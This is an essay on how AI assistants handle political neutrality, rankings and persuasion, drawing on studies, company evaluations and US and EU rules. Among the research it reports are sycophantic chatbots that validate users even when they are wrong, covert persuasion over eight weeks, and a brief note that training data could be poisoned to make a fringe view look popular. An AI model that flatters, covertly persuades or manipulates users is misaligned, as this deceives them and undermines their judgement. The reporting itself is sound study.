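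Stray would include a position if many people hold it or if it matters to many people, and he thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit. Wikipedia's editors similarly have to decide which views are "fringe", but an assistant has to decide again in each conversation. Someone could also exploit the rule by planting text in a model's training data to make an obscure position look popular.

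A neutral rule is harder to apply to settled facts. Stray does not think an assistant should hedge about the shape of the Earth with most users. He would include the best flat-earth arguments for a user who believes them, hoping the opposing arguments will be more convincing. He also expects people who value accuracy to withhold approval from sloppy answers. This safeguard is most needed when one side rejects the evidence, but it is also weakest then, because that side will disapprove of an accurate answer and the rule may favour one that hedges.

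The Berkeley study doesn't show how often this would happen, because the researchers deliberately chose disputes about values. For instance, they asked whether people favour carbon taxes, not whether the climate is changing. Some participants still complained of false balance. One wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". A developer therefore needs to decide which questions are open before applying the rule, and can't do this by measuring approval, because people also disagree about which questions are open.

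### Reflecting a population's views

*For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* (Milli et al., 2026) focuses less on balance than on the risk that users lose the habit of judging for themselves. When someone asks what they ought to do or think, there may be no correct answer. The paper treats reduced user agency as the main failure, which occurs when a model steers people toward a conclusion instead of helping them form their own.

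*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models act as mirrors of society, using a method called simulation-augmented generation, or SAGE. The model chooses a population that suits the question, which the user can change. It then asks simulated members of that population for their views, combines the replies into an answer, and tells the user who was consulted and how representative the answer is. In the paper's example, a question about mandatory national service, the model might simulate people from the user's country and report that some stress military readiness while others stress what conscripts would have to give up.

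Consulting every simulated person would be slow, so the model might pick 10 out of 1,000. Kraiczy and colleagues borrow a method from the theory of fair elections to choose the ten. In its basic form, each simulated person represents a human and has one unit to use, and a place among the ten requires 100 units. The program first counts people as supporters of a response only if they would rate it very highly, then gradually lowers the required rating. Once a response's supporters have 100 units between them, it gets a place and those units are used up. A group of 300 people with similar views can therefore fill three of the ten places.

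In tests on political questions and on personal disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", the researchers' method met their standard of proportional representation more often than random selection or a common clustering method did. But the tests measured how well the ten selected simulations represented the other simulations, not real people. The researchers also left for later work the step in which the model turns ten replies into one answer. This is a large gap, because that step determines which points come first, how they are worded and which are left out.

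*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) warns policymakers against treating simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical outputs, and against simulating any population without its participation. Both warnings apply to an assistant that claims to tell users what a marginalised group thinks.

SAGE and maximum equal approval can also give different results. If 90% of a country supports national service, a proportional method like SAGE gives supporters about nine of the ten places, while equal approval gives both sides the same weight. Both methods are even-handed, but SAGE suits a user who wants to know what the country thinks, and equal approval suits one who wants to hear the arguments. The choice of population also matters, because people young enough to be conscripted may answer differently from the country as a whole.

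### How developers test for even-handedness

AI companies mostly test whether a model treats opposing requests alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair approaches one topic from opposing perspectives, for example Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies had similar depth, engagement and evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and only bullet points for the other would score badly.

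On this measure Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic also counted how often replies acknowledged the other side, and the highest rate was 46%, for Opus 4.1. So a model can score high on even-handedness by writing two equally one-sided essays. This is fair to both parties when they ask for essays, but each user sees only one of the essays.

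Anthropic scored refusals separately, and the rates ranged from nearly zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. The company's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows why refusals are hard to grade. When GPT-5 did the grading, it sometimes passed a pair of replies in which one was pleasant but did not do what the user had asked. Such a pair does not give equal help, because one user gets a polite non-answer while their opponent gets a finished essay.

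*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a different test, meant to keep ChatGPT objective by default and the user in control. The test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI details progress in reducing political bias in LLMs, including GPT-5*. OpenAI found its models nearly objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones. The bias was usually a personal opinion, uneven coverage or language that amplified the user's slant. The company estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That estimate offers limited reassurance, because it counts all responses and most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with politics.

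*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* criticises the companies' tests for considering only the American left-right divide, using no human ratings and defining terms such as "bias" poorly. It also calls the tests proprietary and opaque, which is unfair to Anthropic, which published its prompts and grading instructions.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) extended Anthropic's method beyond English, testing 11 models in 16 languages, and found that 14.5% of the pairs were not even-handed. The failures clustered on gender, immigration and climate change, and were in the same direction in every model. The overall rate depends on the grader. Three grading models rated between 85.9% and 97.2% of the pairs even-handed, though they agreed on the worst topics.

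In a second test, Amayuelas and colleagues had each model write passages for a position, against it and neutrally, then measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two. This "neutral point" changed with the language of the prompt. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation and the choice of model for only 12%. The language effect differed from topic to topic, so a developer can't correct it with a fixed adjustment for each language. But 88% of all the variation came from differences between prompts on the same topic in the same language. The wording of a request therefore mattered far more than the language or the model, and a test that uses one phrasing per topic is a poor measure of how a model usually behaves.

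None of these tests settles whether a model that argues both sides equally well will also stay even-handed when a user asks for advice.

### What US agencies require

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the order forbids models to manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order is an awkward basis for neutrality between sides because it uses one side's views as its example of dogma.

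The Office of Management and Budget's instructions for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), omit that example but keep the rule that developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The word "intentionally" makes this largely a rule about aims, so a developer whose model picked up a lean from its training text would not break it. However, the same paragraph also requires, more broadly, that models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools".

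Officials can't observe a developer's intentions, so they ask for documents. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training or evaluation, guidance for users and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies may also ask for the model's standing instructions and the results of bias tests, including tests that use paired prompts. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) was one of those that passed the requirement on to staff. The memo will lapse in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

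Agencies now apply these principles differently. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to a contract clause drafted by the General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, partly because of its "unbiased AI principles". The final clause mostly drops that term and the ban on partisan judgments, according to Will's later article, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and express uncertainty.

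The GSA clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. On October 20, the Pentagon told its buyers in a memo that compliance with the White House's principles is mandatory, and gave them template contract language they can adapt to the risk of each purchase.

The GSA's version requires less of contractors on paper, but it still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. Officials will have to decide what counts as ideological, which is the same problem as deciding who counts as a side. One official might consider a sentence about climate change factual while another considers it ideological.

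### Letting users choose a lens

The federal rules allow a slanted answer if the user asks for one, so developers have to work out when a user has asked. In Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, the political economist Andrew Hall argues that users should declare a political lens openly. He fears that assistants will otherwise quietly infer users' politics from past conversations and give them the answers they seem to want. Fisher and colleagues would call this kind of personalisation reflective neutrality.

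As a warning, Hall describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model so agreeable that OpenAI withdrew it within days. He also cites his research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, which found that Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans the reverse, but both groups liked neutral answers most. In an article on that research, Harrison (2025) reports that many models can adopt a more neutral stance when prompted and that more users trust them when they do. If these findings hold, an assistant that matches a user's politics may give them answers they would not have chosen.

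Hall built a prototype that gives a neutral answer first and then offers a menu of openly ideological ones. He also sketches three designs for commercial chatbots. An assistant could end its answer with an invitation to see another perspective, which would be simple but easy for users to ignore. It could show two perspectives side by side, which would make answers longer and require someone to pick the two. Or it could ask users to choose a perspective in advance, which would be a nuisance because most conversations aren't political.

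Someone must also write the lenses. Hall suggests political groups, outside developers in an open marketplace, or the companies themselves, working from politicians' published speeches. A reader of his essay asked where the prototype's five lenses came from and why none was Green or social democratic. The menu is itself choice architecture, with an order and omissions. Still, a user who picks a lens from a flawed menu knows that the answer has a slant and can switch to another lens.

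### From political sides to hotels and jobs

Stray bases maximum equal approval on the equal dignity of people who hold opposing views. That reason doesn't apply to hotels, because they aren't people with views. It also doesn't make sense to ask whether the owners of hotels A and B approve equally of a recommendation.

A developer could still use the rule to choose a starting list for people who ask only for "a hotel". The two sides would be travellers who want a low price and travellers who want to stay in the city centre, and the best list would be the one that both groups find as fair as possible. But once a traveller mentions a budget of €90, other travellers' approval hardly matters.

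Treating options equally can do harm in personal advice. Suppose a nurse is choosing between a hospital post with fixed hours and a better-paid agency job without them. If she has said that she needs fixed hours because of her children, that should outweigh the other considerations. Listing four advantages and four drawbacks for each job would create a false balance. This is easier to avoid here than in politics, because her priorities show which considerations matter.

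SAGE does not help the nurse much either, although Kraiczy and colleagues tested it on personal advice. Other people's reactions are useful when someone asks whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. But the nurse's decision depends more on her own priorities, and simulated nurses have no experience of either job.

Paired tests carry over much better. Besides swapping hotels' names, a developer can change the nurse's surname, or make her a man, and see whether the assistant recommends a different job. MediaPost raises the problem of "brand bias", in which models favour certain brands because of the data behind them. Swapping brand names would reveal this bias, which a test built around two political sides would miss. The assistant should still take account of the budget and the children, which are good reasons for a different answer. Uniform neutrality has to mean ignoring only what is irrelevant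 to the request, so the developer needs some view of what is relevant.

Declared lenses carry over most easily, because travel websites already let people sort by price or distance. The nurse could ask for the case for higher pay and then the case for regular hours. But a traveller with no preference who doesn't want to answer questions still needs a list, and none of these rules determines whether price or location should come first. The assistant can pick one and tell the traveller which it used.

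## The view that influence is acceptable when disclosed

Defenders of disclosure think an assistant may influence people as long as they know about it. A traveller who knows that a list favours one hotel can look harder at the others, complain to the operator or try another assistant. And once an operator says its assistant sorts hotels by price, a journalist or regulator can check whether it does.

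De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, quote Hausman and Welch's demand that governments tell people about efforts to exploit their "decision-making foibles", even if this makes the efforts less effective. The philosopher Luc Bovens expected disclosure to have this effect, writing in 2009 that such techniques "work best in the dark". If he was right, telling people about an influence would also protect them from it.

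### What an assistant could disclose

An assistant could disclose at least five things about its answer to the hotel request.

| What it discloses | What it might tell the traveller |
|---|---|
| That the adviser is an AI | This answer comes from an AI system. |
| That the list is ordered | These hotels are ranked. |
| Which option the order favours | Hotel B is first, and people book the first hotel more often. |
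| The criteria | The most central hotels come first. |
| Who pays | Hotel B pays the operator a higher commission than hotel A. |

The notice about AI is the least useful here, because it gives the traveller no information about either hotel. A traveller who knows the criteria can ask for a different ranking, and learning about the commission gives them a reason to doubt the criteria, which the operator may have chosen to sell B.

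De Marco and Douglas distinguish three kinds of fact someone might disclose about a nudge. Environmental facts describe the arrangement, such as B being listed first. Effect facts describe how the arrangement affects people's choices. Nudger facts describe the person behind it, for example that someone who knew the effect put B first to sell it. An operator that discloses only "most central first" has given an environmental fact but no effect or nudger facts.

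Sometimes an operator has nothing more to disclose. If a model favours central hotels only because of its training text, there is no fact about a nudger to disclose. An operator that never measured the effect can't report it either, and a developer can't disclose a leaning in the model that it hasn't noticed.

Transparency can also mean different things. De Marco and Douglas distinguish four standards: the operator would be willing to defend its ranking in public if asked, the operator tells people about it, users can easily find out about it, or users know about it. An operator can meet one of these without the others. If it explains its ranking on a page that nobody reads, it has disclosed the rule, but no traveller knows it.

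### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters they use to rank and recommend items, including which criteria matter most and why. They must also describe any options users have for changing those parameters. If a platform offers several rankings, users must be able to switch between them directly from where the ranked items appear. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Platforms must also label advertisements and name whoever paid for them.

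A hotel platform would therefore have to explain that it ranks by, say, price, distance and reviews, and why it gives price the most weight. The rule on parameters doesn't require it to tell a particular traveller that B gains from being first tonight. The rule also fits a ranked list better than a written answer, because a model that summarises a rail strike has no short list of weighted criteria for its developer to publish. Legislators wrote the rule for platforms that store and spread other people's content, so whether it applies to an assistant depends on how regulators classify the service.

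### Announcing a default

Researchers most often test Bovens's prediction by telling some of the people who face a default about it. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, in *Warning* (2015), asked alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the *New York Times* to complete a practice advance directive, a form on which people say what treatment they would want if they were dying and couldn't speak for themselves. (The paper gives the number of participants as both 758 and 1,027.) The form came with answers already ticked, in favour of prolonging life for some participants and in favour of comfort for others. The researchers told some participants about the defaults before they started and the rest only afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

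Among people who learned of the default afterwards, 46.9% of those with the comfort default chose comfort, averaged over five treatments such as dialysis, compared with 30.2% of those with the other default, a gap of about 17 percentage points. Among people who knew in advance, the gap was about 10 points, so the warning seems to have reduced the default's effect by less than half. When the people who had learned afterwards completed the blank form, the gap was still 11 points.

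The test made it harder for the default to influence participants, because they knew that other people had received the opposite default and so had little reason to read theirs as advice. An assistant's user usually has good reason to read the first hotel as a recommendation.

Steffel, Williams and Pogacar went further in *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016) and told people what the default was meant to do. In one experiment, 429 online workers could take up to ten extra surveys for two cents each. They completed 9.6 surveys on average when the extra ones were already ticked and 7.0 when they weren't, and disclosure made no reliable difference. The researchers also offered free hot chocolate to 210 people at a university. With a sign explaining the default, 90% took whipped cream when it was included as standard and 2% when they had to ask for it. Without the sign, the figures were 100% and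 6%. Across four of their other experiments, the default moved choices by 1.29 standard deviations with disclosure and 1.16 without, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Disclosure did change some choices in an imaginary flat-hunting task with 779 participants. People picked an average of 4.9 premium extras when they learned that the landlord was trying to sell them, instead of 6.1. But disclosure reduced the number whether or not the extras were the default, and the effect of the default stayed the same. This modestly supports telling travellers about commissions. They may become warier of hotel B, though its place at the top of the list will probably still help it.

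Steffel and colleagues think people stay under a default's influence because they don't know how to counter it. A default makes people think first of reasons to keep it. When the researchers asked participants to note why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each item before choosing, the default's effect fell from 4.4 extras to 2.4. Making people wait a minute did nothing. An assistant could use this by asking the traveller for reasons to prefer a cheap room and reasons to prefer a central one before it shows any hotels. But these questions would steer the traveller too, like the restaurant questions Banchio describes, because they focus the choice on price and location.

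### Later replications

Most later experiments had similar results. *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, 2018) reports laboratory experiments in Germany and the Netherlands in which a default encouraged people to give part of their payment to climate protection. The main comparisons involved between 210 and 333 people. The default raised donations, and telling people about its influence, its purpose or both did not significantly change its effect. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers called the results on disclosing the influence "somewhat inconclusive".

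Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt (2023), in *Nudging*, ran a similar study online with 623 people, each deciding how much of €10 to give to an environmental charity. When the default was to give everything, 19% kept it without an explanation and 26–28% kept it with one. Average donations also rose slightly with an explanation, but both increases could have been due to chance. The study is a weak test of whether disclosure removes a default's effect, because the default barely changed average donations, which were €4.27 with it and €4.13 with no default.

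Michaelsen's review *Transparency and nudging* (2024) found one experiment on defaults with real stakes in which disclosure weakened the nudge, reducing the share of people who gave away part of a 50-cent bonus from 62% to 50%. In the study closest to the hotel case, researchers listed products by carbon footprint to encourage greener shopping, and telling people about the order had no detectable effect on what they chose.

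Some researchers have even found that disclosure makes nudges more effective. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov and colleagues, 2022) reports more compliance with online defaults when the people setting them explained them up front. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, pooled 117 results from 23 publications and found that disclosure increased nudges' effectiveness on average. But the increase disappeared when they kept only the studies that included a group with no nudge, and an earlier version of the analysis, covering 19 studies, had found no difference.

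The experiments share several weaknesses. About 88% of the pooled results concern defaults, and only two studies took place outside a laboratory or online panel. Michaelsen points out that the researcher usually sets the default and often benefits from it, so a disclosure can sound like a request. One disclosure said that by going along, participants would "guarantee that we will be able to accomplish our research objectives". In several studies, at most half of the participants could correctly answer simple questions about the disclosure they had just seen. The experiments therefore show what happens when someone announces a default, which is what a disclosure rule would require, but they provide much less information about people who have understood the announcement.

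### Warning people about a flattering chatbot

Defaults are a simple form of influence, but an assistant can also influence people through what it writes. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a quarrel from their own life with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their conduct as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first banner said that the chatbot was an AI. The second added that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also said that such validation harms relationships and well-being.

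The plain AI label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two stronger labels made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and be less inclined to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But they didn't reliably make people less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends.

These results don't prove that the labels were useless. The researchers had decided in advance to call a label ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. For participants' belief that they were in the right, the data didn't rule out an improvement of about 0.2 from the stronger labels. Every participant also used the flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much the flattery influenced them in the first place. Earlier studies that included a less flattering chatbot found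 that flattery made people less willing to repair a conflict.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings change what people think about a chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood. The labels did not change that feeling. The warning was also too general to show which sentences were flattery or what a franker adviser would have said. Someone who learns that a chatbot may be flattering them has no neutral version of the conversation to switch to, whereas they could sort a hotel list by price after learning that it favours central locations.

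### Covert and open persuasion

A larger experiment might seem to show that hidden influence is less dangerous than disclosed influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 Americans use it for four weeks of ordinary tasks, then for eight weeks of the experiment. They instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

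The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a ballot measure, the estimated shifts would be 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The two treatments differed in much more than openness, so this result doesn't show that hiding persuasion makes it weaker or that disclosing it makes it stronger. The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and the topic never came up for 40% of its users. When it did, the sentences naming it typically totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured opinions immediately after the open conversation, whereas a covert remark might have been weeks old. Even when they adjusted for users who never received a covert argument, the covert effect was only 0.068, so rarity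 explains just part of the gap.

The open conversation was open because the chatbot was plainly arguing a case, not because it came with a disclosure that the covert one lacked. All the participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which is itself a general disclosure. To isolate the effect of disclosure, researchers would have to give two chatbots the same covert instructions and tell only one group of users about them.

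In the experiment, people rated the open chatbot 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them than a chatbot discussing autumn. It still changed many of their minds, so recognising persuasion was not enough to stop it. This need not be a failure, since some of them may have heard a good argument.

The covert chatbot's influence was also partly visible to its users, who found it slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies to suggest that such suspicion might weaken persuasion. One linked perceived political bias in a model to less persuasion, and the other found that a short lesson about AI gave people some protection. So some kinds of forewarning may work better than a banner about flattery.

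### Whether people must see an influence to resist it

Philosophers have a related dispute about whether people can resist an influence they can't see. De Marco and Douglas, writing in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, reconstruct a common argument for openness:

1. A nudge is permissible only if it is easy to resist.
2. A nudge is easy to resist only if the person can easily become aware of it.
3. A person can easily become aware of a nudge only if it is transparent.
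4. So a nudge is permissible only if it is transparent.

Barton and Grüne-Yanoff endorsed something close to this view when they wrote that people can avoid a nudge only if they know about it. The philosopher Yashar Saghai's definition of easy resistance requires that a person can, without much effort, both notice the pressure and hold back the impulse it creates.

De Marco and Douglas reject the second step. In their example, a chief executive called Giovanni secretly has unhealthy snacks placed at eye level in the company cafeteria because they cost more. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years, looks for something healthier and buys it. He resists the nudge easily, without knowing that anyone arranged the shelf to tempt him.

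A critic could reply that Jacob resisted nothing, because the snacks never tempted him. De Marco and Douglas therefore add Liliana, who is on a diet and does feel tempted, partly because of where the food is. Like Jacob, she doesn't know about the nudge, but she reminds herself why she started the diet and walks past.

Another objection is that Liliana resists only her own craving, since resisting a nudge means intending to defy it. De Marco and Douglas agree that intending to defy a nudge is one way to resist it. But if it were the only way, the first step of the argument would become implausible, since it would make a weak nudge seriously wrong just because people hadn't noticed it, even if they could ignore it without effort.

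Jacob and Liliana are convincing counterexamples, but both already know what they want. In the hotel case, they resemble the traveller with €90 to spend, who books A whichever hotel comes first. Loewenstein and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked participants whether they would rather live longer or suffer less. More than three quarters chose comfort under either default, with or without a warning. Telling a traveller with no settled preference that B comes first doesn't give them a reason to prefer A, even though such a traveller might seem to need disclosure more.

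Disclosure can even make a nudge harder to resist. De Marco and Douglas imagine an employer that enrols staff in a pension by default and tells them it did so to increase their savings. Employees may take this as expert advice and be less inclined to opt out. A traveller might react the same way if an assistant says it listed a hotel first because it suits most visitors.

### Disclosure as accountability

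De Marco and Douglas leave open whether there are other reasons to be transparent. The best one is accountability, which disclosure can support even if it doesn't change what the traveller books. Sunstein wrote that nudges "should be visible, scrutinized, and monitored", and officials, journalists and rival companies can do this without every user taking part. If an operator says it ranks by distance and an auditor finds that hotels paying higher commissions keep moving up, the auditor has evidence of a broken promise. Velez and colleagues add that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies, so outsiders can look for it by repeating the same prompts and watching for changes. This works even when the operator discloses nothing, but a published rule gives outsiders something to check the replies against.

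Under this defence, disclosure need not protect the person making the choice. An audit next spring may improve the list for later travellers, but it won't help someone who books the wrong hotel tonight. Publishing a ranking rule also does little unless someone has the time and access to check it and the power to make the operator change it.

Disclosure can also benefit an operator more than its users. In another of Steffel and colleagues' flat-hunting experiments, with 817 people, participants thought the landlord more ethical, and were more willing to deal with him again, when he explained the default before they chose rather than afterwards. The default influenced them just as much either way. A company could earn trust by disclosing an influence and still profit from it.

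Accountability also requires a standard for judging the operator. An auditor might confirm that hotel B paid for first place and that the assistant told every traveller so, but that doesn't settle whether an assistant should sell first place at all. One way to decide is to ask what the travellers would accept.

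## The view that influence is acceptable when the user would endorse it

Under the endorsement standard, an assistant may put hotel B first if the traveller would approve of that on reflection. The traveller doesn't have to notice the influence, and the assistant doesn't have to treat the hotels equally. This matches how people tend to react when they learn about an influence. Many would object to a ranking based on secret commissions, but few would mind that an assistant had quietly moved hotels with bedbugs to the bottom. The standard works less well when the influence itself changes what the traveller approves of.

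### Four kinds of approval

A traveller can approve of an assistant's influence on their choice of hotel in at least four ways. They may like the list when they see it, or still be glad of the booking a month later. Their approval may be hypothetical, meaning that they would approve if they had time to think and knew about the commission, the hotels left out and how the order of the list affects their choice. Or they may have approved of the method in advance, for example by telling the assistant to put quiet hotels first, whichever hotels that favoured.

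These can conflict. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), the philosopher Daniel Hausman describes a friend called Mary, who is a borderline diabetic. On Tuesday she eats two helpings of chocolate mousse, fully aware of the risk, and on Wednesday she wishes she had more self-control. An assistant that ordered the mousse for her would have her approval on Tuesday and lose it by Wednesday. If she had told it the week before to keep desserts away from her, it would have prior approval for an influence she might resent at the table. It also isn't obvious that she judges better on Wednesday. Hausman allows that Mary may really be "a repressed epicure" who hasn't shaken off an ascetic upbringing.

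The standard goes back to Thaler and Sunstein, who wrote in *Nudge* that they wanted to make people better off "as judged by themselves", not by the preferences of "some bureaucrat". Hausman points out that this could mean people judge the nudge or the outcome. He assumes it means the outcome, since many people never notice the nudge. It is also unclear whether people must actually be better off or only believe that they are. Thaler and Sunstein wanted to improve lives, but they also said they had no view of their own about which choice is better, which leaves only people's belief that they are better off. That is a weak test for an assistant, because flattery can also leave people satisfied.

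### Sunstein's choice engines

Sunstein has since made the fullest case for assistants that steer people toward what they would want. He proposed AI-powered "choice engines" in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) and developed the idea in *Brave new world?* (2025) and *Liberal AI* (2026). A choice engine recommends or arranges options for a particular person, correcting for what they don't know and for biases such as neglecting the future. Sunstein mainly wants to reduce "internalities", the harm people do to their future selves, as when someone buys a cheap fridge that is expensive to run. Choice engines might also account for harm to others, such as pollution.

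Personalisation matters to the case because an ordinary nudge treats everyone alike. Sunstein (2024) gave the example of home energy reports, which utilities send to help customers save money and energy. Some customers dislike the reports so much that they would pay not to get them, so sending reports only to people who want them and would benefit could do more good. Warning labels on sugary drinks have the same problem. In research that the Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus discusses in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), the labels had little effect on people with poor self-control, while people who didn't need the warnings reacted more strongly and disliked them.

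People care about different things, so Sunstein wants them to remain largely free to reject an engine's advice. He also expects some engines to have biases, including new ones nobody can anticipate, and some companies to use engines to exploit their customers, so he calls for legal safeguards against deception and manipulation. But even without deception or manipulation, an engine needs some way to tell a customer's mistake from an unusual taste, since a traveller who keeps booking expensive central hotels may be careless with money or may hate taking the bus.

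### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the Spec's five core values is facilitating human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

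The Spec makes limited use of hypothetical approval. In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. If a user might later regret an angry email, the model can mention this. But it must not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. A model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment". Mowshowitz summarizes the position as warning people that they are being idiots and then letting them go ahead.

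OpenAI had given a related reason earlier in the year. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it wrote that if models obeyed or refused instructions based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

Anthropic comes closer to stating the endorsement standard outright. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, it treats reliance as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, but someone who has said they want to improve probably does. Anthropic also asks Claude to treat any influence it would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign.

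OpenAI's rule works well for the email, because the assistant can ask before anything happens. It is harder to apply to a hotel list. The assistant can ask whether price or location matters more, but it can't get approval for every detail of the presentation, since the request for approval also has an order and a wording. It still has to guess which of those details the user would accept. Under the new Spec, it should use earlier conversations and stored memories as evidence of the user's preferences. If the assistant helped form those preferences, that evidence will partly reflect its own influence.

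### When the influence produces the approval

Suppose an assistant sends half of the undecided travellers to hotel A and half to hotel B, and a month later asks them all which they prefer. Their answers could follow four patterns.

| Guests sent to A prefer | Guests sent to B prefer | Lists their guests endorse |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Only the list favouring A |
| B | B | Only the list favouring B |
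| A | B | Both lists |
| B | A | Neither list |

If both groups prefer the same hotel, their approval gives the operator a reason to favour it. But if each group prefers the hotel it stayed in, guests endorse both lists, and the operator can't use approval to choose between them. Perhaps A's guests came to like the tram ride through the suburbs, while B's guests got used to stepping out into the old town. Philosophers and economists call these preferences *endogenous*, because the influence they are supposed to justify also produced them. An operator could then promote whichever hotel pays more and truthfully report that its customers were happy.

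This can happen without much change in a person's tastes. Hausman argues that many employees have no fixed preference among retirement plans and form one when they face the choice. Those whose employer enrolled them by default may later say they are better off. But this may be due to cognitive dissonance, the tendency to adjust one's attitudes to fit what one has already done, in which case they would have been just as satisfied outside the plan.

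The economist Robert Sugden pressed Sunstein on this point in a 2017 article on whether people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles. Sunstein accepted in a 2018 reply that the problem exists. He distinguished people who had clear preferences beforehand or know they have a self-control problem from those who would be content with either outcome or whose preferences depend on the nudge. He conceded that the "as judged by themselves" test doesn't identify a single best nudge for the latter group.

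Sunstein went on to call people's own judgements "the lodestar", then wrote, "The lodestar is welfare", with people's judgements serving as a good but imperfect test of it. Hausman thinks the second statement retracts the first. If approval is only evidence of welfare, a designer needs a separate idea of welfare to recognise when that evidence is misleading. Sugden offered a way to reconcile the two statements, which is that designers should defer to people's judgements *because* those judgements are good evidence of what benefits them. That is reasonable when both groups of guests prefer the same hotel, but when each group prefers its own, their judgements give conflicting evidence about which hotel benefits them more.

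The problem is much worse for what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, which teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Her standard example is becoming a parent. Before having a child, people can't know what it will be like for them, and afterwards they judge with preferences that parenthood has changed. In a 2019 paper applying the idea to nudges, Paul and Sunstein accept that the "as judged by themselves" test can fail to settle which way to steer someone facing such a choice. Choosing a hotel is rarely transformative, but people also ask assistants whether to emigrate, leave a marriage or change careers, and there "informed reflection" would require information that nobody can have in advance.

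### Attempts to repair the standard

One repair is to ask what people would prefer if they made no errors of reasoning, rather than what they actually choose. Thaler and Sunstein contrast real people with "Econs", the perfectly rational agents of economic theory. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden argued in 2016 that this way of judging nudges assumes each person has an inner Econ, "trapped inside and constrained by an outer psychological shell". On this view, a nudge is good if it satisfies the inner Econ's preferences.

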